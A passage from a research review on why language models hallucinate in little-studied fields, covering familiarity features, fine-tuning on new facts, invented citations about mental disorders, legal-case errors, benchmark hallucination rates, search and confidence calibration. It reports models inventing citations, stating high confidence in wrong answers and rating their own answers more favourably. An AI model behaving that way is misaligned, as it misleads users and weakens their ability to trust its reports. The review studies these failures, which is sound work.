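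The model's attention mechanism may be part of the explanation. When the unknown-name feature is active, the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a name attend less to that name. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, and the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training taught the model to use a familiarity signal it already had.

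*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a related mechanism that Anthropic's researchers reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model treats a name as unfamiliar by default and declines to answer, but features for known names can switch off this refusal. A familiar name, such as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's, may switch it off even when the model lacks the fact the user wants.

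Technical terms could have the same effect, though nobody seems to have tested this. Suppose a user asks what detector spacing avalanche researchers recommend when they map layers of snow with the Radon transform, the mathematics behind Allan Cormack's scanner. Plenty of text covers the transform's use in medical imaging. If the familiar term switches off the refusal, the model may give a precise figure that suits a hospital scanner, even if its training text had nothing on snow. A question about an obscure instrument that only avalanche researchers use might be safer, because the model could decline when it doesn't recognize the name. If so, newcomers to a field have most reason to be careful when their question contains only well-known terms.

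Experiments so far have not tested this case directly. Ferrando and colleagues tested names rather than technical terms, and they left out names about which the model got exactly one fact right, which may be the closest match to a half-familiar subject. *Entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a small independent test, comes a little closer. It reports that the model, working in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that manipulating the familiarity features still worked on this false belief. The features can therefore operate normally even when the stored fact is wrong.

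Some models contain other warning signs. In an older Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that responds to text about undisclosed or unknown information. Among questions the model went on to answer, the feature could distinguish those it would get wrong from those it would get right, but only moderately well. Given one random question of each type, the feature would identify the one the model would get wrong about 73% of the time.

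### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning a model on more text from a sparse field can increase its errors instead of reducing them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned models on questions and answers, varying how many of the answers were new to the models. The models learned new facts much more slowly than examples that matched what they already knew. As they learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose linearly with the number learned, and they became worse at using their existing knowledge.

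*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) helps explain this. When a fine-tuned model faces a question it can't answer, its response tends to resemble those paired with the unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data.

A laboratory might fine-tune a model on 1,000 questions about soil fungi, 600 of which the model could not already answer. Nothing in the model connects those 600 questions to the right species, but it can quickly learn to answer questions about fungi with a Latin name. It will then probably give a Latin name when asked about a fungus outside the 1,000. Kang and colleagues found that changing the responses to the unfamiliar examples changes this behaviour. If the laboratory replaced those 600 answers with "I don't know", the model would be more likely to say so when asked about another fungus it knew nothing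 about. But then it would not learn the 600 facts that the laboratory wanted to teach it.

Later work qualifies this account. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, so the names of the fungi might appear in answers about plants. It also criticises earlier studies for mixing different types of knowledge and relying mainly on closed-book questions. Kalai and colleagues note that in Gekhman's experiments, fine-tuning on new information could reduce hallucination at first, before increasing it. Stopping training early might therefore avoid some of the harm, but the model would have learned few of the new facts.

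*Gradual Learning* (2024) describes research in which models did better on tests after fine-tuning on facts they could probably already recall than after fine-tuning on everything. That helps teach a model how to answer, but it does little for a field whose facts are missing. Repeating facts, which helped in Miao and Kearns' experiments, also has risks. They measured false statements about the facts they were teaching, whereas Gekhman and colleagues measured damage to other knowledge, so a laboratory that repeated its fungi examples might get fewer false statements about fungi and still damage the model's other knowledge. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

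### Is an unseen statement always a blind guess?

Kalai and Vempala assume that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This assumption, which they call regularity, is the most disputed part of their theory. It seems reasonable for lunches and birthdays but not for most of science. A chemist, for example, can say that one compound nobody has made is more plausible than another. Kalai and Vempala accept that their assumptions may fail for facts with a mild systematic component. They also prove weaker versions of the bound that allow some unseen statements to be more likely than others. These bounds weaken further as the differences in likelihood grow.

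Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) extend the objection in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. A discovery is by definition a true statement that the training text doesn't contain. If all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, and false ones were vastly more common, almost none of a model's new statements would be discoveries. Yet models have made discoveries, such as the result on the Watson integral.

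Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a frontier of candidate statements, which are plausible given the training data but may be true or false. If a model draws from candidates with an average probability γ of being true, it will make γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each false statement. That is one discovery per false statement if γ is 50%, and one for every nine if γ is 10%. Singletons are now also a good sign, because they indicate that the source holds facts missing from the training text, some of which the model may be able to discover.

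To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B to propose materials with given chemical elements and properties. They counted a discovery when a model named the exact formula of a material that entered a public database only after the training data cutoff. A singleton here was a combination of elements that appeared once in the fine-tuning data. The models recovered more materials when the data contained more singletons, even when the researchers held the number of different combinations fixed. In a separate test on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, discoveries and false formulas increased together.

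The objection changes what the theory means for science, but thin training text can still cause harm. The frontier exists because chemistry has rules that limit which formulas are plausible. Where a field's facts are arbitrary, such as the result of a single survey, a model has little to reason from, and the original argument still applies. A cross-field question often involves both rules and arbitrary facts. A model might sensibly infer that a method would work on avalanche data and then invent the name of a group that has tried it.

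Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration doesn't help a model avoid hallucination if it says anything new and regularity holds, even though the bound gets weaker as δ grows. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, almost all of them will be false, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for choosing the right ones. It can avoid hallucination entirely only by repeating statements from the training text.

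However, their proof defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training text might produce, whether or not it is true of the world. Das and Srivastava also tested their idea only on very simple models that generate customer reviews, and they say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern language models. They add that outside feedback could reduce hallucination without stopping a model from saying new things. The independent numerical checks that Schwartz required for Feynman integrals are an example of such feedback.

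Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested whether training in one science helps with another. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on the materials data plus data from genomics, where the task was to propose changes to DNA sequences. The model generally recovered more materials when more of the genomics examples were singletons, though the trend was uneven. A model fine-tuned on the genomics data alone did much worse on materials, and the share of singletons made no difference there. In this experiment, examples from a well-documented science could supplement the target field's own data but not replace it.

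## Do models make more errors in less-studied fields?

If having little training text on a subject leads a model to invent answers, the model should invent more answers about subjects with a smaller literature. This is hard to test because little-studied subjects may also differ from well-studied ones in other ways. Results are easiest to interpret when the model, task and discipline stay the same and only the subject changes.

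### Three disorders and one model

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with three mental disorders in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. Major depressive disorder has a large literature and binge eating disorder a moderate one. Body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with slight or imagined flaws in one's appearance, is the least studied. In June 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4o for a general review of each disorder and a specialised review of its digital treatments. They requested about 2,000 words and at least 20 citations for each review.

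GPT-4o produced 176 citations. The researchers searched for each one in Google Scholar, PubMed and other databases, and if necessary in the journal issue where it should have appeared. They counted a citation as invented if they found no publication that closely matched its title and authors.

| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, specialised review | Invented, both reviews | Real citations without errors |
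|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

GPT-4o invented a far smaller share of the citations for depression than for either of the other disorders. The real citations often had a wrong year, volume or page number, and these errors were most common for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o gave a DOI, the code that identifies an article online, for 33 of the invented citations, and 21 of those codes led to a real article about something else, so a working link did not guarantee that a citation was real.

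Another possible explanation for the invented citations in the specialised reviews is that GPT-4o ran out of suitable papers before it reached 20. Researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, but only about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. A shortage of papers can't explain the pattern in the general reviews, because each disorder has far more than 20 papers about it. In those reviews, the share of invented citations was 3% for depression, 17% for binge eating disorder and 32% for body dysmorphic disorder.

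The main weakness is that GPT-4o wrote only one review for each prompt. The significance tests treat the 176 citations as independent, but the citations came from six reviews, so one unusually bad review could have changed the result. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

Comparing whole disciplines is less informative. Linardon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 invented 27% of its citations in the natural sciences and 23% in the humanities, which was not a meaningful difference. Both areas include heavily studied and little-studied subjects, so their averages are poor evidence of how sparse text affects errors.

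### Counting the documents behind each answer

Outsiders can't see how much of GPT-4o's training text was about each disorder. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by studying models with public training data. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

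The counts were approximate. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

Questions about rare facts might be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also checked how well people answered them. Five people had answered each question with the relevant text in front of them, and the researchers scored each person's answer against the other four. People did best on the rarest facts, where the models did worst. The rare questions were therefore no less clear than the others, and their answer keys were no worse.

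The researchers then tested whether missing text causes wrong answers. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. They chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the collection), and trained a second model on the rest.

The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two models did about equally badly on questions that had few. The second model had also received less training overall, but Kandpal and colleagues describe that effect as slight. This experiment is the strongest evidence that a lack of text causes errors, although its questions were general trivia, not science.

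Using a model from a different developer may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five text collections and found that facts rare in one were usually rare in the others, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97. They also estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM model, to do well on rare facts. That estimate assumed that only size would change, and newer models are much better at recalling obscure facts.

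### Obscure cases and famous judges

American case law is another test, because lawyers write far more about some cases than others. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on more than 800,000 queries about federal cases. Some were simple, such as who wrote an opinion, while others were harder, such as what legal question a case had settled. On questions with a directly checkable answer, the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

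The models made the fewest errors about the Supreme Court, more about the appeals courts, and the most about the district courts, where most federal cases begin. Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference. Fewer than 120 people have ever served on the Supreme Court, so a guess about who wrote one of its opinions is more likely to be right than a guess about who wrote a district court opinion.

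Comparing Supreme Court cases with one another avoids that problem. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by prominence, measured by how central each was in the network of citations between cases. The models made fewer errors about more prominent cases, but for every model except Llama 2, the error rate dropped sharply only for roughly the most prominent tenth.

However, the models did not always do better on material that specialists consider important. Lawyers generally consider the appeals court for the District of Columbia the most influential appeals court, yet the models did worse on its cases than on those of any other, a result Dahl and colleagues call counterintuitive. A researcher entering a new field therefore can't assume that a model will know a topic well because experts consider it important.

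The wrong answers also tended to involve well-known names. When the models were asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, they named a few justices much too often. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story and PaLM 2 favoured John McLean. If models make the same kind of mistake in science, they may credit an obscure method to a famous researcher, and a newcomer would probably believe it.

### Not knowing and answering anyway

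A model gives a wrong answer only when it lacks the right one and fails to abstain. A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, measures the two separately. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The models had to answer without outside sources and were told that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

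If a model gives c correct answers, p partly correct answers and i incorrect ones, and abstains a times, its scores are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, so it can be high even when a model gives few wrong answers overall. A model that gets 95 of 100 questions right and the other 5 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. The net score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones equally, and abstentions count as zero.

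In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The table below combines launch results from Jackson and colleagues with current ones from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The share of wrong answers, the net scores of the two older models and the accuracy of Gemini 4 Carbon are calculated from the published figures.

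| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

At launch, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, and only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. About a year later, the best accuracy was 68% on a harder set of questions. Models now recall many more obscure facts than the largest BLOOM model did, but recalling more has not always made them guess less. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 is right more often than Gemini 4 Carbon but gives more than four times as many wrong answers.

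This difference would matter more in a less-studied field. Suppose two models each lack the answers to 80% of a field's questions, and one has Fable 5.1's hallucination rate while the other has Carbon's. The first would answer about 55% of all the questions wrongly, and the second about 9%. A model's hallucination rate may vary between fields, so these figures show only how much abstention could matter.

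A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. On 3 November 2026, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reported benchmark results in which Carbon was the model least likely to hallucinate. Artificial Analysis now lists a lower rate, 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. But a model could reach 0% by never answering, and it would have ranked fourth at the benchmark's launch with a net score of zero. Every model at launch attempted at least 42% of the questions.

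The published results by subject don't show which subjects are hardest, because Artificial Analysis scales the scores within each subject, from the best model to the worst. The scores only allow comparisons between models. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. A user who needs a model for one subject should therefore check the scores for that subject as well as the overall ranking.

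### Harder questions, newer facts and worse answer keys

Unscaled scores by subject would still be hard to interpret, because Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the benchmark difficult. For example, if today's models could answer 900 of 1,000 questions from a dense field and 500 of 1,000 from a sparse one, dropping every question they could answer would leave 100 dense-field questions and 500 sparse-field ones. A later model might answer 40% of each remaining group, which would make the fields look equally difficult even though the earlier models failed five times as many questions in the sparse field. Jackson and colleagues' filter was less strict, but any filter of this kind tends to hide differences between fields.

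The benchmark also contains few truly sparse fields. Jackson and colleagues chose areas that together account for 44% of American wages, and many of their sources come from the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries.

New facts can make models look worse at a field than they are, because little has been written at first about even an important result, and it may appear after a model's training ends. Dahl and colleagues found that models made the most errors on the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases and the fewest on those from 1953 to 1969. The errors on old cases suggest that newness isn't the whole explanation. In the original AA-Omniscience, fewer than 2% of the questions had answers that first became available in 2025, so newness probably had little effect on the launch scores.

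Linardon and colleagues asked for papers from the past ten years where possible but did not match the ages of the papers across disorders, so the less-studied disorders may have had a larger share of recent papers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) controlled for age more carefully in its questions about research papers. Half the papers had 5 to 30 citations and half had more than 1,000, but all dated from 2023 or earlier, so the models could have seen both groups in training.

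Errors in an answer key can also make a model look worse in a sparse field, where the tester has fewer sources to check against. GPT-5 wrote and revised the AA-Omniscience questions from authoritative sources. If it misread a source, a model that answered correctly would lose marks. Linardon and colleagues' method would have a similar problem in a field whose journals are missing from the databases, because real articles would be counted as made up. This probably did not affect their results much, since the big databases cover research on all three disorders.

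Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment controls best for these problems because it changed the training text but kept the questions the same. Dahl and colleagues used the same types of question at each court level, which removes some differences in difficulty. Both studies used models that are now several years old.

There is therefore good evidence that having less text on a subject causes models to give more wrong answers about it, but nobody has established how large the effect is in the strongest models of late 2026. A February 2026 review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia), concludes that models still fail on rare and specialised knowledge and that these failures remain "poorly characterized".

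### Does search close the gap?

Search nearly solves the problem for short questions about facts that are easy to find online. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. About 3% of the answers in the test's answer key are probably wrong, so the model could not have scored much higher.

Search helps less when answers are longer. HalluHard begins conversations with 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, and a second model writes follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge finds the source, retrieves its full text where possible, and checks whether it supports the claim. About 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed this check without search, and about 30% failed with it.

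In many of the remaining failures, the model cited a real source for a claim the source did not contain. In one example, the model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but added that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when SimpleQA includes only questions whose answers should not change over time. A newcomer to a field might check that a paper exists but not read it closely enough to catch an error like this. Errors also became more common later in a conversation, as models built on their earlier mistakes.

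These percentages are somewhat uncertain because the judge agreed with human annotators about 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The two annotators agreed with each other about 93% of the time.

Retrieval can reduce the advantage of well-documented subjects without removing it. Kandpal and colleagues found that when a search system located a relevant document, the model depended much less on its training text. But the search systems worked slightly better for facts that appeared in more documents.

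A model also needs some knowledge of a field to search it well. Jackson and colleagues point out that it must understand a question's context and acronyms to search efficiently. Vocabulary gaps make this harder.

Search helps less where papers are not online, so it probably helps most with subjects that were already well covered, but none of these studies compared well-indexed literatures with poorly indexed ones. HalluHard couldn't easily make that comparison, because its judge also relies on web search and its error rate includes only claims that can be verified. Its medical questions came from guidelines that anyone could download.

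### Questions that need two fields

None of these studies tested questions that require knowledge of two fields. AA-Omniscience assigns every question to one topic, and each of Linardon and colleagues' reviews covered one disorder. The studies' results may therefore underestimate the errors a researcher would encounter when using a model to connect fields.

Kandpal and colleagues looked at questions for which fewer than five training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer. For those questions, the number of documents that mentioned only the subject, or only the answer, no longer predicted whether a model would be right. Large separate literatures on fish oil and Raynaud's phenomenon might therefore do little to help a model recall a fact that connects them. A model may still be able to work out a connection by reasoning, as Swanson did.

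A direct test could use questions that each need one fact from field A and one from field B. The tester would first ask the model about each fact separately. If the model knew 90% of the facts in each field, and knowing one fact did not make it more likely to know the other, it would know both facts for 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the combined questions. A score well below 81% would mean the model had trouble connecting the fields even when it knew both facts.

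## Does a model's confidence fall when its accuracy does?

Wrong answers about a sparse field would do less harm if a model's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Researchers measure confidence in three ways. The first uses token probabilities from inside the model. If the model gives the letter B a probability of 0.7 on a multiple-choice question, its confidence in B is 70%. Companies often don't let users see these numbers. The second is the percentage a model states when someone asks how sure it is. Anyone can ask for this percentage, but the model generates it like any other text, so it may not match the token probabilities. The third is the model's wording, which can range from hedges such as "I think" and "it is likely" to plain statements.

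### One score for two fields

The usual score is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in a dense field at 90% confidence and gets 88 right, then answers 100 questions in a sparse field at 85% confidence and gets 55 right. Its confidence fell by 5 percentage points while its accuracy fell by 33. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 2 points in the dense field and 30 in the sparse one, so the pooled error is (2 + 30)/2, or 16 points. A user who subtracted 16 points from the model's confidence in both fields would underestimate its accuracy in the dense field (74%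 instead of 88%) and overestimate it in the sparse field (69% instead of 55%).

The choice of bins can also change the score. If the model had answered 98 of the dense-field questions correctly, it would have been underconfident there by 8 points. Separate bins for 85% and 90% confidence would give an error of 19 points, but a single bin would give only 11, because the two errors would partly cancel.

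A model that gives every answer the same confidence can be perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help to identify the wrong answers. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Confidence assigned at random would score 50% on average. The model in the original example scores about 70%, even though it is 30 points too confident in the sparse field.

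### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. That average combines errors in opposite directions, as the results on two American admission tests show:

| Model | Logic puzzles: right | Logic puzzles: confidence | Reading questions: right | Reading questions: confidence |
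|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 99% | 83% |
| GPT-o3 | 97% | 82% | 98% | 76% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the test where it got most questions wrong than on the one where it got nearly all of them right. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show a milder version of this, called the hard–easy effect, in which they are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Difficulty depends on who is answering. The logic puzzles were easy for GPT-o3, and it was underconfident about them.

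These tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another, LifeEval, that varies only the difficulty. For example, a model is told that an American man has lived to at least 25. It guesses his age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the true probability for any guess. With a margin of 20 years, the models' average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. With a margin of 1 year, the figures were 34.2% and 9.6%. The true probability therefore fell by 82 points as the margin narrowed, but confidence fell by only 46.

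Reasoning models did much better. Michael and colleagues measured how quickly overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence fully adjusts to difficulty and 1 means it doesn't adjust. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the six others 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored almost exactly 1. Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables, since about 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of memorisation. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.18 even though its answers showed almost no such signs.

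LifeEval may nevertheless overstate how well models would adjust their confidence in a sparsely documented field. Its questions make their difficulty obvious, since a margin of 1 year is clearly harder to meet than a margin of 20. But a question about an obscure soil fungus can look just like one about a famous fungus, with no sign that the model should be less confident.

### Rare programming languages

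Programming languages are a closer comparison for sparse fields, because some have far less public code than others. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and o1, on multiple-choice questions about 37 languages. The models were most overconfident about the languages they did worst on, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. They were better calibrated or even underconfident on Python and JavaScript.

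The paper also compares its results with three popularity rankings and reports rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.80 between rarity and overconfidence. It is unclear what these figures measure, because their table refers to the models' perceived performance instead of their overconfidence. Several other correlations in the paper use the difference between two kinds of confidence, so they don't compare confidence with accuracy. The direct comparison of stated confidence and accuracy for each language is better evidence.

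The name in the title comes from a 1999 study by psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. They tested students on humour, logic and grammar, and found that those with the lowest scores overestimated themselves the most. Kruger and Dunning thought that people who lack a skill also can't notice their mistakes.

Others think the pattern is a statistical artefact. Krueger and Mueller argued in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) that it arises because most people rate themselves above average and because estimates are only loosely related to scores, so people with extreme scores tend to give less extreme estimates. Magnus and Peresetsky added in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2022) that scores have an upper and lower limit. A student who usually scores 95 out of 100 has little room to guess too high and plenty of room to guess too low, and the reverse is true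 for a very weak student. Magnus and Peresetsky asked 665 students in Moscow to predict their statistics grades, and found that random error on a bounded scale was enough to reproduce the pattern.

Researchers still disagree about the effect. An article in The Psychologist defends it by citing a study that sorted students by their grades in earlier courses, so that bad luck on one test could not put someone in the bottom group. The effect was smaller in that study but still present. Critics replied in the same publication that the pattern still comes from artefacts, which are worst when researchers use one score both to rank people and to judge their estimates.

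Chance is unlikely to explain the results on code. Most of the languages had 1,000 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points when accuracy is near 50%. Even Ceylon, with only 90 questions, has a standard error of about 5 points. Ranking the languages by popularity also avoids using the same score both to rank them and to compare them.

However, a model can show this pattern without any special inability to recognize its own incompetence. Suppose a model's confidence is always 45% plus half its accuracy. In a language where it is right 90% of the time, its confidence is 90%. In one where it is right 40% of the time, its confidence is 65%, which is 25 points too high. This is the hard–easy effect again, and *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) suggests that it may also explain the Dunning–Kruger effect in people, because a task that is hard for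 a person of low ability is easy for someone more skilled.

The code paper does not establish the cause. Whatever the cause, the harm to users of rare programming languages is the same, because the model's confidence falls too little to match its drop in accuracy. The study covers only programming, and nobody seems to have ranked scientific fields by how much training text they have and compared models' confidence with their accuracy in each.

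### When the right answer is missing

A model can also face a question it has no good way to answer. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) created such questions for *When Confidence Fails* by replacing the right option in 500 items from Indian medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Every other option was then wrong, so a model's confidence in any of them should have been close to zero.

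| Model | Average confidence, original question | Average confidence, right option removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Wrong with at least 80% confidence, right option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81% | 69% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 86% | 38% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 97% | 16% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 100% | 24% | 76% |

GPT-5 chose a wrong option more often than GPT-4o did but was less likely to be very confident in those answers. Llama's stated confidence went up, although its token probabilities suggested that it was uncertain. The option it chose had an average probability of only 28%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

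The test is a little unfair because the description of the patient was still complete, so "insufficient information" was not strictly true. A model that could produce the right answer might have selected the option closest to it. That could explain why a model chose a wrong option, but not why its confidence in that option was 97%.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, for example that some clinical details might be incomplete. The warnings removed nothing from the questions, so accuracy barely changed. Confidence barely changed either, which the researchers regard as a failure. But GPT-5's stated confidence of 80% to 81% was already close to its accuracy of 82% to 84%, so there was no good reason for it to fall. Mistral was overconfident with or without a warning, stating at least 97% confidence while getting only half the answers right.

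### Post-training and trust in one's own answers

Token probabilities tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, but post-training can change that. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

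The base models had an average calibration error of about 6 points. Post-training raised it to 19, and putting the questions in the usual chat format raised it to 22. Accuracy improved by about 5 points over the same two steps. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe earlier research that offers one reason calibration worsened. Developers often use a second model to score answers during post-training, and such models tend to give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right.

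The same paper reports a test of whether models rate an answer as more likely to be right when it appears to be their own. The researchers showed each model a question and an answer, placing the same answer either in the model's earlier turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. The models gave percentages that were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared to be their own. When they chose from a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2 also gave higher ratings to answers that appeared to be its own, by 11 and 22 points.

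A user can take advantage of this by pasting a model's answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be right. The test probably exaggerates the benefit, though, because the models had to judge all four options for every question. Three-quarters of the answers they saw were wrong, so anything that lowered their confidence in every answer would have improved calibration. Even when the answers seemed to come from the user, the models' confidence in the four options added up to between 135% and 243%, instead of 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report results by subject, so it is unknown whether models overtrust their own answers more in sparse fields.

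### Rewards for being right

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The model tries a problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, regardless of the model's confidence.

This reward favours certainty. Suppose some problems look alike to a model, but the answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. If the model gave A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, it would be well calibrated, but it would earn an average of only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 per problem. It would earn 0.60 by always answering A. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

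In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, rose during training from 88% to more than 98% on problems from a mathematics contest. Its accuracy also rose, from about 28% to 43%, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy did not widen. But the model became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Across five mathematics tests, this discrimination, measured from its stated confidence, fell from 61% to 53%, barely better than guessing.

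Adding a penalty for poor calibration to the reward for correct answers can help, but the two aims conflict. Training an overconfident model to answer correctly more often also tends to raise its confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. Ma and colleagues therefore had the model write its reasoning and answer, then a confidence score. They trained the answer only for correctness and the score only for calibration.

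The target for the confidence score combines the result of the current attempt with the model's success rate across all its attempts at that problem. If the model gets three of eight attempts right, its success rate is 37.5%. With equal weight on both parts, the target is about 69% for a right attempt and 19% for a wrong one. Including the success rate makes the target less dependent on luck, while including the result of the attempt teaches the model to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

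These are the averages over the five mathematics tests, using stated confidence:

| Training | Right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 43.5 points |
| Reward for right answers only | 57.4% | 37.2 points |
| One reward for answers and calibration | 56.5% | 13.9 points |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 12.8 points |

The model trained with a single combined reward was almost as well calibrated, but it was less accurate on harder problems. On the 2024 contest, it got 33% right, compared with 42% for the model trained with separate rewards. Ma and colleagues found similar benefits for code. But they tested only one model, and their method needs thousands of problems that a program can mark. A sparse field rarely has those, so its users would have to hope that good calibration learned on mathematics carries over.

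### Do models know what they know?

There is also good evidence that models can judge their own knowledge. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes 2022 research in which larger models were well calibrated when evaluating their own answers, and several models learned to predict whether they knew the answer to a question.

More recent models can do well even without special training. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and random guessing at 25% confidence scores 0.1875.

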